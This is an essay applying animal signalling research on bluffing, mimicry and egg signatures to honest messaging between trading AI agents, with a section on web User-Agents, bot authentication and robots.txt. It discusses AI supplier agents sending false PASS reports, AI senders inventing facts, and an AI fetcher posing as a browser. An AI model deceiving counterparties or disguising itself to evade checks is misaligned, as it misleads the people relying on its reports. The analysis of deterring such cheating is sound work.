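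Understating strength also caused problems. Wasps that behaved dominantly despite having faces that signaled weakness did not attract extra attacks, but their contests were more likely to end with neither wasp in charge. This differs from the car dealer who undersells a car. A supplier's agent that sends FAIL for sound brackets would also cause trouble, at least by delaying a sale that both companies want.

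Lachmann and colleagues had left open why an animal would bother to punish a liar, since punishment takes effort and other animals share the benefit. Tibbetts and Izzo propose that the punisher acts in its own interest and that the harm to the bluffer is a by-product. A wasp whose opponent has a strong face but behaves weakly keeps fighting because it may well win, and gain a higher rank than if it had trusted the face. Tibbetts and Izzo acknowledge that it is hard to measure what a wasp works out during a fight, so their explanation fits the results but they did not test it directly.

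The harm can continue after the fight. Science Focus' *Paper wasps punish rivals with poker faces* describes a later experiment in which rivals harassed painted bluffers for longer afterwards, and the bluffers' levels of a hormone linked to dominance fell.

The same marks do not work as signals everywhere. *How does communication evolve?* (Sheehan and Jernigan, 2024) reports that at least 80% of the wasps measured in New York and Michigan have black facial marks, compared with roughly 40% of nest-founding queens in Italy and 20% in a Spanish population. Researchers in Spain found no sign that the marks work as signals, even when they repeated the American experiments, and the Italian results are mixed. Cool temperatures during development made the marks of Spanish wasps larger and more broken, without any link to body size.

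Conventional signals depend on local usage, so their meaning should vary somewhat between populations. A facial pattern that frightens rivals in Michigan, for example, may have no effect in Spain. But the failed replications mean that the American results apply to some populations of one species, not to paper wasps in general.

### The sparrow's bib

For decades, the male house sparrow's black bib was the textbook example of a badge of status. Supposedly, a large bib marked a dominant bird, and other birds attacked those that wore one falsely. Dawkins and Guilford cited studies of several bird species in which dominant birds attacked birds with high-status plumage more often than those with low-status plumage.

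In 2018 Alfredo Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues combined published and unpublished data on house sparrows in *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias*. They found that the average link between bib size and dominance was small and uncertain, with signs that the published literature had exaggerated it. If bib size is a poor guide to rank, there is little need to explain what keeps it honest.

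Experiments on two other bird species, by Sievert Rohwer on Harris's sparrows and by other researchers on great tits, supported the idea that birds punish a mismatch between plumage and behaviour, but critics later objected to the methods. Tibbetts and Izzo treated their wasps before the rivals met so that familiarity could not affect the outcome.

Lachmann and colleagues' argument still holds without the house sparrow example, because their proof concerns what is possible and they presented the sparrow as an idealized case that was already "somewhat contentious". But their prediction about which animals use cheap signals now has weaker support.

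### Blue jays that could lie

Wasps and sparrows use signals that evolved. In *Why not lie?*, Polnaszek and Stephens instead trained pairs of captive blue jays to play a signalling game, which let them directly change how much effort a signal took. Red lights, visible only to the sender, showed whether the state of the game was "true" or "false". The sender then hopped to one of two perches, and the receiver in the next cage chose a perch in response. The receiver earned food if its choice matched the actual state. In some treatments, the sender also earned food when the receiver chose correctly. In others, the sender did better if the receiver acted as though the state was "true", whatever the lights showed. To make signalling take more effort, the researchers required the sender to fly back and forth several times before it could use a perch.

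When both birds wanted the same thing, senders were honest and extra flying made no difference. When their interests conflicted, senders often lied if signalling took little effort and became more honest as it took more. The more reliable the signals were, the more receivers followed them.

Polnaszek and Stephens's model explains why a cost that is the same for honest and false signals can work. Let the sender gain 1 when the state is "true" and the receiver believes it. When the state is "false", the sender gets *a* if it fools the receiver and *b* if it doesn't. If a signal costs *c* in either state, the sender does best to be honest when

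*a* − *b* < *c* < 1.

For example, if fooling the receiver is worth 0.6, any cost between 0.6 and 1 deters lies while leaving honest signals worthwhile. This range exists only because honest success is worth more than a successful lie. A supplier gets paid the same for a weak batch as for a sound one, so *a* − *b* is 1 and no such cost exists. Charging every supplier a flat fee to send PASS would therefore not keep weak batches out.

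Polnaszek and Stephens took their results as support for the handicap principle. Számadó and Penn, in *Why does costly signalling evolve?*, called the experiment unusually clever but disagreed. The jays stayed honest at no cost when their interests agreed, which contradicts Zahavi's claim that signals in general need a handicap. Zahavi's explanation also requires the waste to be visible, but the receivers could not see the extra flights. Finally, Polnaszek and Stephens imposed a cost on true signals as well as false ones. Számadó and Penn argue that the senders would have been just as honest if only false signals had carried a cost.

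In their reply, *Why are signals reliable?*, Polnaszek and Stephens (2015) took the more moderate position that costs can be necessary for honesty, but not always.

Számadó and Penn also objected that jays learning to hop for food pellets reveal little about how signals evolve. This objection matters less for AI agents, because developers train them with rewards. A jay that learned to signal honestly because dishonesty was no longer rewarded may be a closer parallel to them than a wasp that inherited its facial markings.

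### Why some cheating persists

The wasps and jays suggest that punishment can work, but somebody has to find the cheats. Dawkins and Guilford's 1991 paper is about the effort and risk this involves. The thing that makes a signal hard to fake often also makes it slow or dangerous to check. A red deer stag that wants an honest measure of a rival's strength has to roar at full rate itself, because the rival starts slowly and speeds up only if the challenger keeps up. Both may end up exhausted. A female sage grouse that prefers males who attend the display ground regularly has to spend days there herself.

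Dawkins and Guilford argue that receivers will often settle for a less reliable signal that saves them effort. The signaller saves effort too, so both sides gain. Receivers then "probe" only now and then, challenging an animal to see whether its signal is true. Probing is worthwhile when cheats are common. When cheats are rare, a receiver that probes will probably pick a fight with an animal that really is strong, so honest signallers protect the cheats among them.

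Dawkins and Guilford made this argument in words, but a short calculation shows how it works. Let a receiver gain *g* by exposing a cheat and lose *h* by challenging a truly strong animal. If a share *x* of those that signal strength are cheats, probing pays when *xg* > (1 − *x*)*h*, or

*x* > *h* / (*g* + *h*).

With *g* = 9 and *h* = 1, the threshold is 10%. If fewer than 10% of signalers cheat, receivers stop probing, so cheating becomes safe and more common. Above 10%, receivers probe more and cheating declines. If *h*, the loss from a mistaken challenge, is 3 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 25%.

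This formula does not include *D*, the damage that a cheat suffers, so in this simple version a harsher punishment does not change the share of cheats. It only lets receivers probe less often.

Animals seem to check more when more is at stake. In the research that Dawkins and Guilford review, birds were more likely to respect a badge when food was scattered than when it lay in a clump worth fighting over. Tibbetts and Izzo report something similar in wasps, which rely on a rival's face alone in short contests over things of little value but test the signal when the contest is longer or the prize is valuable. In *An experimental analysis of receiver economics*, McLinn and Stephens found that blue jays relied on a signal most when they were uncertain, the signal was reliable, and using it took little effort.

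Animals can keep responding to a signal even when it is often false. Hurd describes studies of birds in which about half of all alarm calls came when no predator was there, which let the caller take food while the rest of the flock hid. The flock still responds, presumably because missing a meal is much less harmful than ignoring a real hawk. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* states that even in a model with costly signals, "the ideal of perfect honesty will almost never be met". Hurd compares the receiver to someone in a city where 5% of the $20 bills are counterfeit, and people still accept the bills but treat each as worth $19.

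Partial honesty may also be easier for evolution to reach. Scientific American describes a model by Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger in which some low-quality animals send the high-quality signal. This mix of honest and dishonest signaling is stable whether sending the signal reduces an animal's fitness a lot or only a little, and simulated populations evolved to reach it. A fully honest equilibrium can be stable in theory even when there is no obvious way for a population to reach it.

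Whether such a system counts as "honest" depends on the definition. It does if honesty only requires that receivers gain on average by heeding the signal. Dawkins and Guilford think this definition trivializes honesty, because it could cover a system in which "cheating and mimicry were rife". It would probably also be too weak for a buyer of ceiling brackets, who needs each one to hold.

### Which conditions AI agents can meet

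Applying these findings to AI agents is an argument by analogy, but several of the conditions look achievable. A buyer can test a few brackets by breaking them, so the supplier's claim is verifiable in Lachmann and colleagues' sense. In MixTalk, the game with checkable and uncheckable claims, one AI sender mostly stopped inventing facts when the receiver automatically saw the truth about everything the sender mentioned. A contract can also punish false messages far more precisely than a wasp's bite does, by setting a separate penalty for each kind.

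A wasp probes when it benefits from probing, so some cheating persists. A company can instead commit in advance to auditing a fixed share of the batches it buys, even in years when it finds nothing wrong. If the audits are frequent enough and the penalty is large enough, cheating becomes unprofitable, and the 10% in the calculation above no longer applies. But once suppliers behave, the company will be tempted to save money by skipping audits.

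It also matters who gains from an audit. A wasp that tests a suspicious rival may win a higher rank. A buyer that tests before paying gains similarly, because it avoids paying for a weak batch. If it tests after an irrevocable payment, most of the benefit goes to other buyers, who can then deal with a more careful supplier without testing it themselves. Each buyer would therefore rather leave the testing to someone else.

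A weak wasp risks injury when it enters a contest, but an AI agent has no body to injure. It loses nothing when a buyer catches it cheating unless somebody has arranged a penalty. The supplier has to pay that penalty, and the prospect of paying has to influence the agent through its instructions or training. Short notices reduced cheating by Claude Sonnet in the Truthgate experiments, so a described penalty can influence an agent without hurting it. But if the supplier trains its agent only on sales closed, a fine the supplier pays months later may not change the agent's messages at all.

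Fights between animals test strength, so challenging an animal that bluffs about its strength exposes the bluff. But if a buyer's agent challenges PASS by arguing, it learns only which agent argues better. To check the claim, it has to test the brackets or get the result from someone who did.

Identity is also less reliable among agents than among animals. A wasp has the same face in every contest, and a jay can recognise the voice of a former companion. A supplier's agent that has lost its reputation can return under a new name unless its credential ties it to the same company. It can also keep its name but change its behaviour overnight if the company replaces the model behind it, and its past honesty is then poor evidence of how it will behave.

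Finally, an animal bluffs one rival at a time, while a program can send the same false PASS to fifty buyers in a second. If each lie earns $100 and the first audit comes after all fifty have paid, the supplier has made $5,000. A penalty equal to the gain from the one lie the auditor found would take back only $100 of that.

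## Cheap signals that are copied, and how receivers respond

A penalty deters cheats only if somebody can find and punish them. Many animals also deal with mimics that are never punished, often because the mimics belong to another species and leave as soon as the trick has worked. The nearest equivalent among AI agents is an outsider that has never made a bracket and sends PASS under a real supplier's name. The buyer's agent can't punish an outsider it can't trace, but it can decide how much evidence it needs before it responds.

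*Mimicry* (Kikuchi and Pfennig, 2012) describes three roles: a species that others copy, a mimic that resembles it, and a receiver that confuses the two. None of the three has to intend anything. *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (Searcy and Nowicki, 2005) calls a false signal deceptive if the receiver responds as though it were true and the sender benefits, and an error if the sender doesn't benefit. By that definition, a supplier's agent that reports a test it never ran deceives the buyer if the supplier gets paid as a result, whatever the agent intended.

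### When copying pays

Let a copy cost the mimic *c* to produce and bring it a gain *g* whenever a receiver responds, and let *r* be the share of receivers that respond. Copying pays when

*rg* > *c*.

*c* is low when a signal is easy to produce, and *g* depends on whether an outsider can benefit from the response. As copies spread, receivers have less reason to respond and the share *r* falls, so copying benefits the copier most while copies are rare.

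How rare copies need to be depends on how much a mistake harms the receiver. Suppose a predator gains 1 from eating a harmless snake and loses 50 from biting a venomous one. It does best to leave both kinds alone unless more than 50/51, or about 98%, of the snakes with that pattern are harmless. Harmless copies can therefore far outnumber the venomous originals and still be safe. A buyer is in the opposite position because it risks harm by heeding the signal. If a weak batch would do great damage, nearly every PASS has to be true for the signal to be worth heeding.

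In 2001 David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig tested a real version of the snake example, to see whether the coral snake's rings protect the harmless kingsnakes that share them. According to UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001), the team made about 1,200 snakes from plasticine, which keeps tooth marks, and placed them at 40 sites in Arizona and the Carolinas. Coral snakes lived at only some of the sites. Each set of three replicas had one with a kingsnake's rings, one with the same colours in lengthwise stripes, and one in plain brown. Predators that ignored pattern would have aimed a third of their attacks at the ringed replicas.

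Endeavors, a research magazine at the University of North Carolina, reports that ringed replicas in Arizona received about 13% of the attacks where coral snakes lived and about 50% where they did not. In North Carolina, outside the coral snakes' range, the replicas received 65%. The person who scored the tooth marks did not know where each replica had been. On one Arizona mountain, predators behaved differently at sites no more than about three miles apart.

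Rates above a third suggest that some predators preferred ringed snakes, perhaps because they had learned or evolved to treat the pattern as a sign of food. In later tests outside the coral snakes' range, predators singled out ringed replicas only in a region where harmless snakes with a close copy of the pattern lived. Whether predators treat the rings as a sign of danger or of food can therefore depend on where they live.

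Shine, Brown and Goiran (2022), in *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, spent 18 years counting the colour forms of a non-venomous sea snake near Nouméa, New Caledonia, which range from black to banded. Each form gained more new members in years when it was unusually rare, and fewer when it was unusually common. This pattern would be expected if a disguise works less well the more snakes have it, though the counts alone don't prove that mimicry is the cause.

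Mimics can copy signals of social rank as well as signals of danger. According to *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, a 2026 review, some species may resemble a socially dominant species to gain access to its food.

Copying can persist even when the receiver's mistake is fatal. Males of many firefly species flash a coded pattern as they fly, and a female of the same species answers after a set delay. In 1965 the biologist James Lloyd reported that predatory females of the genus *Photuris* answer males of other species with the right timing and eat those that approach. A male that ignored every answer would avoid these predators but never mate, so responding remains worthwhile as long as enough of the answers come from females of his own species.

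Oxford University Press's chapter summary describes similar traps, in which a signal imitates something the receiver needs to respond to, such as food or a predator. To escape, the receiver has to get better at telling the copy from the real thing and respond differently to each. A male firefly can't do this if the copied flash is identical to the original.

### Copies that change when they stop working

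The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gives alarm calls when it sees a predator, and other species flee when they hear the calls. It also gives false alarms when a babbler or meerkat has found food. The victim runs for cover, and the drongo takes the food.

*Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, 2014) reports 688 attempted thefts by 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert. Stolen food makes up 23% of what drongos eat, by weight. The birds used 51 types of call in false alarms, and 45 of these copied other species' alarms. Each drongo had between 9 and 32 types.

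To find out why drongos need so many types of alarm, the researchers played recordings to 22 pied babblers that were handling food. Each babbler heard three alarms, 20 minutes apart. When all three were of the same type, the babblers went back to feeding sooner after the third. When the third was of a new type, their response did not weaken.

Wild drongos take advantage of this. In 151 repeated attempts on the same target, they changed their call about 74% of the time, and were more likely to change it if the previous attempt had failed. After a failure, drongos that switched calls stole food more often than those that repeated the same call, although this comparison is based on only 60 attempts (*p* = 0.045).

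Babblers mistakenly learn to distrust a particular call instead of the drongo that makes it. They haven't yet learned to distrust a new alarm, and the species that the drongo copies may keep them trusting it by using it honestly. Babblers would be worse off if they ignored drongos altogether, because many of the drongos' alarms are true, and babblers that rely on a drongo as a lookout spend less time watching for predators themselves.

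Flower suggests that a species able to recognise individual callers could judge each one by its record across all its calls. Cunha and Griesser found that Siberian jays do something similar, responding more to former group members than to neighbours. Receivers can also judge a call by the situation. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) note in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* that tufted capuchin monkeys often ignore alarms that other capuchins give while competing for food.

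An AI agent writing free text can keep rewording a false claim, much as a drongo changes its call. A buyer's agent that learns to distrust "our lab ran the full test" may still believe the same claim in other words. If suppliers can send only PASS or FAIL, they have no new wording to try. But if the buyer's agent tracks reliability only by word, one cheat will make it distrust every supplier's PASS. It has to track reliability by sender, which requires a credential that a cheat can't easily discard.

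### How much evidence to require

A receiver that can't rule out copies has to weigh the risk of accepting a copy against the risk of rejecting a genuine signal. Birds whose nests may contain a cuckoo's egg face a simple form of this choice. A bird that accepts a foreign egg may raise a cuckoo instead of its own young, while a bird that rejects one of its own eggs loses a chick.

Let *f* be the share of eggs that are foreign, *A* the cost of accepting a foreign egg, and *R* the cost of rejecting one of the bird's own. The bird looks at an egg and sees a pattern *x*. A fraction *P*(*x* | own) of its own eggs look like that, and a fraction *P*(*x* | foreign) of foreign eggs do. If the bird accepts eggs with this pattern, its expected cost is *f* × *P*(*x* | foreign) × *A*. If it rejects them, its expected cost is (1 − *f*) × *P*(*x* | own) × *R*. It should accept when the first cost is lower,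 which means when

*P*(*x* | own) / *P*(*x* | foreign) > *fA* / [(1 − *f*)*R*].

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the pattern favours "own" over "foreign". The right side is the ratio the bird should require.

Suppose accepting a foreign egg does three times as much harm as rejecting one of the bird's own. The bird should then accept an egg only if the chance that it is foreign is below 25%, so it needs stronger evidence when foreign eggs are more common. If 10% of eggs are foreign, the required ratio is 0.33, and the bird should keep an egg even if its pattern is twice as common among foreign eggs as among its own. If 30% are foreign, the required ratio is 1.29, and the bird should reject some eggs whose patterns are slightly more common among its own eggs than among foreign ones.

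If the copies are perfect, the ratio on the left is always 1. The bird should accept everything while fewer than 25% of eggs are foreign, and reject everything once more than 25% are. A bare PASS works the same way, because honest suppliers and impostors send the same word. It can be useful for years and then become useless to honest suppliers as soon as the share of impostors exceeds the limit.

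The bird can do better when the copies are imperfect. Suppose it scores each egg by how much the egg differs from the bird's usual pattern. Its own eggs score 0 on average and foreign eggs score 2, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the errors at the best cutoff for this gap of 2 between the averages, and for a gap of 4.

| Foreign eggs | Required ratio | Gap between averages | Own eggs rejected | Foreign eggs accepted |
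|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 2 | 6% | 33% |
| 30% | 1.29 | 2 | 19% | 13% |
| 10% | 0.33 | 4 | 1% | 4% |
| 30% | 1.29 | 4 | 3% | 2% |

When foreign eggs become more common and the gap stays at 2, the bird becomes stricter. It accepts a smaller share of foreign eggs but rejects three times as many of its own. An honest supplier would be harmed in the same way if a buyer became stricter because of other companies' fraud. A wider gap reduces both errors.

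The best cutoff minimizes the average loss per egg, not the number of mistakes. With 30% foreign eggs and a gap of 2, the bird misjudges 17% of all eggs. A looser cutoff would reduce that to 14%, but more of the mistakes would be the more harmful kind, and the average loss per egg would rise from 0.25*R* to 0.31*R*. Turner, Spike and Magrath (2023), in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, found something similar in a mathematical model of animals that listen to another species' alarms. The most useful alarms came from callers that faced similar dangers to the listener. These callers made more errors in total, but fewer of the errors that would harm the listener most. A buyer comparing two tests for brackets should likewise ask which mistakes each one makes.

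### Do animals follow the rule?

In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve worked out how an animal's acceptance threshold should shift in six kinds of situation. Some of Reeve's models describe a guard, which must accept or reject each visitor. Others describe a searcher, such as a female looking for a mate, which can pass over one candidate and wait for the next. A buyer's agent that has just received PASS from its usual supplier resembles the guard, while one choosing among suppliers is closer to the searcher. A guard's threshold depends on the same quantities as the formula above, namely how often it meets each kind of visitor and how much harm each mistake does.

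Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, reviewed 361 papers that cited Reeve's work. Only 45 directly used it to form a hypothesis. About 80% of these found what the models predicted, 9% found otherwise, and 11% had mixed results. Honeybee guards, for example, admit more bees from other hives when nectar is plentiful and robbery does less harm. Predators attack imperfect copies of coral snakes less often where they are more likely to meet real ones.

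This is good support for the guard models, but Reeve co-wrote the review, and it counts papers without combining their data as a formal meta-analysis would. More than three quarters of the direct tests were of a single guard model, and none involved an animal that searches repeatedly. In some of the failures, animals made more of one error without making fewer of the other.

A more troubling exception comes from paper wasps whose nests contained a parasitic species. They should have become stricter with intruders, but they made more errors of both kinds. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasites may have impaired the wasps' ability to discriminate. The formula assumes that a mimic can change only the evidence, not the receiver's ability to judge it. That assumption may not hold for an AI agent that reads free text, because irrelevant friendly talk swayed the models in Buyl and colleagues'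 experiment.

The formula also treats each decision separately. In Turner and colleagues' model, prey should respond to more alarms as predators become more common, but only up to a point, because an animal that flees every time will starve if predators are everywhere. Similarly, a buyer that rejects every doubtful batch will eventually run out of brackets.

Animals can adjust their thresholds quickly. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* reports that grey bushchats mostly accepted blue model eggs, but most rejected them after researchers had simulated parasitism with a different, more obvious foreign egg.

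An agent could update its threshold in the same way, but other parties could exploit this. For example, a supplier might send a buyer's agent obviously false messages under invented names to make the agent too strict with the supplier's competitors.

### Signatures on eggs

Some birds have evolved better proof of identity, which corresponds to the wider gap in the table. The cuckoo finch of southern Africa lays its eggs in the nests of several small warbler species. Each female warbler lays eggs with her own colours and markings, which biologists call signatures. A cuckoo finch's egg may match one female's eggs very well, but it can't match every female's.

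The copies don't fully match even the typical eggs of the species they imitate. In *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (2011), Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens compared cuckoo finch eggs with those of two host species. In the nests of tawny-flanked prinias, the finch's eggs generally had larger markings than the prinias' eggs, with more of them concentrated at one end. In the nests of red-faced cisticolas, the finch's eggs were lighter than the cisticolas' eggs and had smaller, more evenly spread markings.

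A third species, the zitting cisticola, is better than either at telling its own eggs from foreign ones. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (Dixit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its eggs fall into distinct types. The background is blue or white, and the markings are large or small and dark or pale. These traits could combine into eight types, but no eggs have large dark markings, which leaves six.

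The researchers replaced one egg in each of 90 nests with an egg from another zitting cisticola. The owners rejected 51 of the 52 eggs that differed in type from their own and accepted 35 of the 38 that were the same type. They threw out one of their own eggs in only one nest. Using photographs of real cuckoo finch eggs and the birds' observed behaviour, the researchers estimated that zitting cisticolas would accept 15.2% of the parasite's eggs and prinias 34.7%.

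Distinct types help because they leave few borderline cases. A female whose eggs are all blue with small dark specks can reject any egg that looks different without risking her own. If there are *n* equally common types, a foreign egg of a random type is accepted with probability 1/*n*, or one in six here. Prinia eggs vary continuously, so a prinia has no clear cutoff, and accepting fewer foreign eggs means rejecting more of its own.

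Eggs that come in distinct types are the closest thing in the animal research to a legible pass/fail message. Human observers who sorted the eggs by eye could predict nearly every time whether a host would accept or reject an egg. But Dixit and colleagues compared only four species, so some other difference between the species might explain the result. They also point out that distinct types may not last. If parasites copy the common types, a host female whose eggs fall between types will escape them, and enough such females would blur the types together.

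Information theory gives a way to compare signatures. Eight equally common types would carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while six would carry about 2.6. The zitting cisticola's signature loses about 0.4 bits because its traits are not independent. Its large markings are always pale. Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, used this method to measure nine aspects of eggs' colour, brightness and pattern, and found that the signatures of species with parasites carry more information.

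Signatures that vary between individuals can defeat even excellent copies. African cuckoos lay their eggs in drongos' nests, and the eggs look almost exactly like the drongos' own. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, found that differences between individual drongos' eggs still protect the birds, because a cuckoo egg that perfectly copies the species will usually fail to match the eggs of the particular female whose nest it is in.

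However elaborate the signature becomes, the bird still only decides whether to keep the egg or throw it out. Similarly, an agent can check a 512-bit credential and make a one-bit decision. The word PASS can stay short and still become harder to fake if the credential attached to it gets longer.

Agents' credentials differ from birds' egg patterns in two ways. First, a bird checks eggs against a pattern it produced itself, while a buyer's agent has to get the supplier's credential from a source it trusts before the first deal. Second, a program can copy any fixed string it has seen, however long, whereas a cuckoo finch can't change the pattern on its egg after looking into a nest. A credential that is repeated unchanged in every message therefore gives no protection once an impostor has read one of those messages.

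### Passwords and changing tags

Superb fairy-wrens, small Australian songbirds, appear to teach their chicks a password before they hatch. In 2012 Diane Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues reported that mothers call to their eggs, and that the chicks later beg with a distinctive element from their mother's call. When the researchers swapped eggs between nests, the chicks' calls resembled the foster mother's more than the genetic mother's, so the chicks must have learned much of the password in the egg. Cuckoo eggs hatch sooner, which may leave the embryo too little time to learn it. *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk* (2013) summarizes the finding that parents use the presence or absence of the password to decide whether to feed the brood or abandon it.

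The password may not be very secure. According to *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*, newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos, which usually grow up in fairy-wren nests, already beg much like fairy-wren chicks. When researchers moved them to the nests of another species, the buff-rumped thornbill, their calls changed over the following days to sound very similar to those of thornbill chicks. The parents might still detect a single missing element in an otherwise good imitation. But if every chick repeats the password aloud, a cuckoo can learn it by hearing it and adjusting its own call, or by trying different calls until a parent feeds it. An agent's password has the same weakness if the agent sends it in readable form or if the receiver allows unlimited guesses.

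Another defence, which comes from the theory of altruism, is to keep changing the tag. If altruists all had green beards and helped only others with green beards, cheats could grow them too and take the help without giving any. In 2006 Vincent Jansen and Minus van Baalen modelled populations in which beards come in many colours and the genes for colour and altruism are only loosely linked. When cheats take over one colour, altruists with a rarer colour do better and spread, until cheats acquire that colour too. No single tag stays reliable, but altruism can persist because the tags keep changing. When the model tied colour and altruism tightly together, the population became unstable and lost its altruists.

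Birds' eggs provide a rough parallel in the wild. *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* compares photographs of eggs from 414 prinia clutches and 162 cuckoo finch eggs collected between 1970 and 2020, focusing on the complexity of their patterns. The parasitic finches' eggs evolved rapidly but remained imperfect mimics because the prinias' eggs were evolving away from them.

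Changing a tag helps only if the receiving agent gets the new one before impostors can copy it. Suppose copying takes four days. If the two companies change the tag every ten days, copies work on six days out of ten, but if they change it every four days, copies never work. The buyer's agent must have the new tag on the day it comes into use, or it will reject its own supplier. The companies can arrange this by privately agreeing on a schedule in advance, which evolving species cannot do.

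### Who pays for better recognition

Better signatures and closer checks both take effort. *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure* (Sheehan and Reeve, 2020) presents a model in which a buyer doesn't reduce fraud by putting more effort into checks. The receiver and the genuine party both put effort into accurate recognition, while the mimic puts effort into confusion. The receiver's chance of correctly choosing the genuine party is roughly the share of total effort that goes into accuracy, much as in the contest model of persuasion.

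Let the genuine party gain *G* if the receiver recognises it correctly, and let the mimic gain *M* if the receiver gets it wrong. As long as all three invest something, and the receiver's costs rise with the square of its effort, the chance of correct recognition settles at

*G* / (*G* + *M*).

The receiver's stake does not affect the result, because if the receiver has more to lose and tries harder, the genuine party reduces its effort by exactly the same amount. Sheehan and Reeve use this to explain why some birds keep feeding cuckoo chicks that look nothing like their own. The cuckoo chick's life depends on the mistake, and no other party gains as much from preventing it.

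In the bracket trade, suppose a genuine supplier gains $100 when the buyer recognises it, and an impostor gains $300 when the buyer doesn't. The buyer would choose correctly only 25% of the time, however much it spent on detection, unless it spent so much that suppliers stopped bothering. Instead paying genuine suppliers $200 more for each order in which they proved their identity would raise this to 50%.

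That is a poor return for $200, and it follows from the assumption that the same effort achieves as much for the mimic as for the genuine party. That assumption doesn't hold for digital signatures. A supplier can produce one in a fraction of a second, but an impostor without the supplier's secret key can't afford to forge one, so its best option is to steal the key.

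## Earlier fixed signals on the web and in trade

Until recently, a browser or bot identified itself to websites with a line of text that any other program could copy, rather than with a secret key, and sites decided how to treat it on that basis. The web still relies on several short written signals of this kind, and international trade has a much older one, the letter of credit. The history of each signal depends largely on who gained by faking or ignoring it, how hard it was to check, and what a cheat stood to lose.

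### Why browsers call themselves Mozilla

A browser sends its name and version with each page request, in a line called the User-Agent. In the early 1990s the browser Mosaic sent "NCSA_Mosaic". Its rival Netscape sent "Mozilla", short for "Mosaic Killer", according to WebAIM's *History of the browser user-agent string*. Netscape could display frames, which divide a page into panes, but Mosaic could not. Site developers therefore adopted an acceptance rule that sent the page with frames to Mozilla and a plainer one to every other browser.

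Microsoft's Internet Explorer could also display the better pages, but the rule excluded it because of its name. Microsoft responded by sending "Mozilla/1.22 (compatible; MSIE 2.0; Windows 3.1)", with the real name in brackets. *User Agents of Change* says Microsoft made this change after a first version that didn't claim to be Mozilla, but *A brief history of the User-Agent string* shows the first version already using Mozilla's name. Later browsers faced the same choice, and Chrome now sends a line containing the names Mozilla, AppleWebKit, Gecko and Safari as well as its own.

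Internet Explorer had borrowed the name "Mozilla", but it could show frames, which was what site developers cared about. They had checked for a name because it was easier to read than a list of abilities. Internet Explorer users got better pages, and sites lost little at first because they were still sending frames to a browser that could show them. But once every browser sent "Mozilla", the word no longer distinguished them, and a new browser that used only its own name got worse pages.

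Developers eventually turned to feature detection, in which a page runs a line of code to test whether the browser supports what the page needs. The test takes a fraction of a second, and a browser that faked the result would only show its own user a broken page. A buyer that accepts PASS only from well-known suppliers repeats the sites' original mistake, because it shuts out newcomers with sound brackets and gives them a reason to trade under someone else's name.

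### Bots under borrowed names

Bot operators have more to gain from a false name. Many sites block unknown bots but admit Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search engine, because they want to appear in search results. A blocked bot may get in by sending Googlebot's name. The site can check whether the request came from one of Google's internet addresses, but this check works less well for bots run by smaller operators. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) point out that companies that rent cloud servers use addresses belonging to the cloud provider. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may have a bad reputation from an earlier owner.

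Other bots look like human visitors. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, asked AI services questions about web pages on two sites that the researchers controlled. The program that fetched pages for xAI sent the User-Agent of an ordinary browser. It made a median of six requests per question, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks. Of 100 requests the researchers checked by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies, so the addresses did not identify it as a bot either. The researchers could recognise it because they had given each service a web address with a different tag, but an ordinary site owner has no such tag to look for.

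Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, propose signed requests instead. In their protocol, known as Web Bot Auth, a bot's operator publishes a public key at a web address. The bot signs part of each request with the matching secret key and includes the public key's address. The site fetches the key, checks the signature, and can store the key for later visits. The site and the operator need no earlier contact. The operator can replace its key without losing its reputation, because sites recognise the operator by its address, not its key.

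A valid signature proves only that the sender held a key listed at that address, not that the bot is harmless or has permission to be there. The protocol is also not designed to stop an operator with a bad record from abandoning its address and setting up another. Meunier and Major intended it for honest bots that want sites to recognise them.

Anyone who observes a request signed with the minimum version can also reuse the signature for other pages on the same site until it expires, because the signature covers the site's name but not the page. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare, which already verifies these signatures for its customers, recommends about one minute, according to *web-bot-auth*.

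The same page gives 30 April 2026 as the working group's deadline to submit its specifications for approval. In September the protocol was still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes many internet standards. Signing is optional, so a site can't yet conclude much from an unsigned request. It may come from a person, a cheat or an honest bot that hasn't adopted the protocol.

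### A file of permissions

A signed name settles who is asking for a page, but not whether the site wants them to have it. Since 1994, site owners have stated that in a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site that automated visitors may fetch. Two lines are enough to close one folder to every bot:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /private/
```

Any party can compare a request with this rule and reach the same conclusion. A site owner can also easily find violations in the server's log, as long as the bots use their real names. But the file does not block anything, and the standard sets no penalty for ignoring it.

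Search engines had a commercial reason to comply with robots.txt, since they depended on sites for content and sent visitors back. AI services return fewer visitors. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a rival protocol with payment, reports data in which Google users clicked a cited source only 1% of the time when an AI summary appeared. It describes robots.txt as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system". Between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers went from almost nonexistent to covering more than a quarter of the text that web-text collections draw from the most actively maintained sites.

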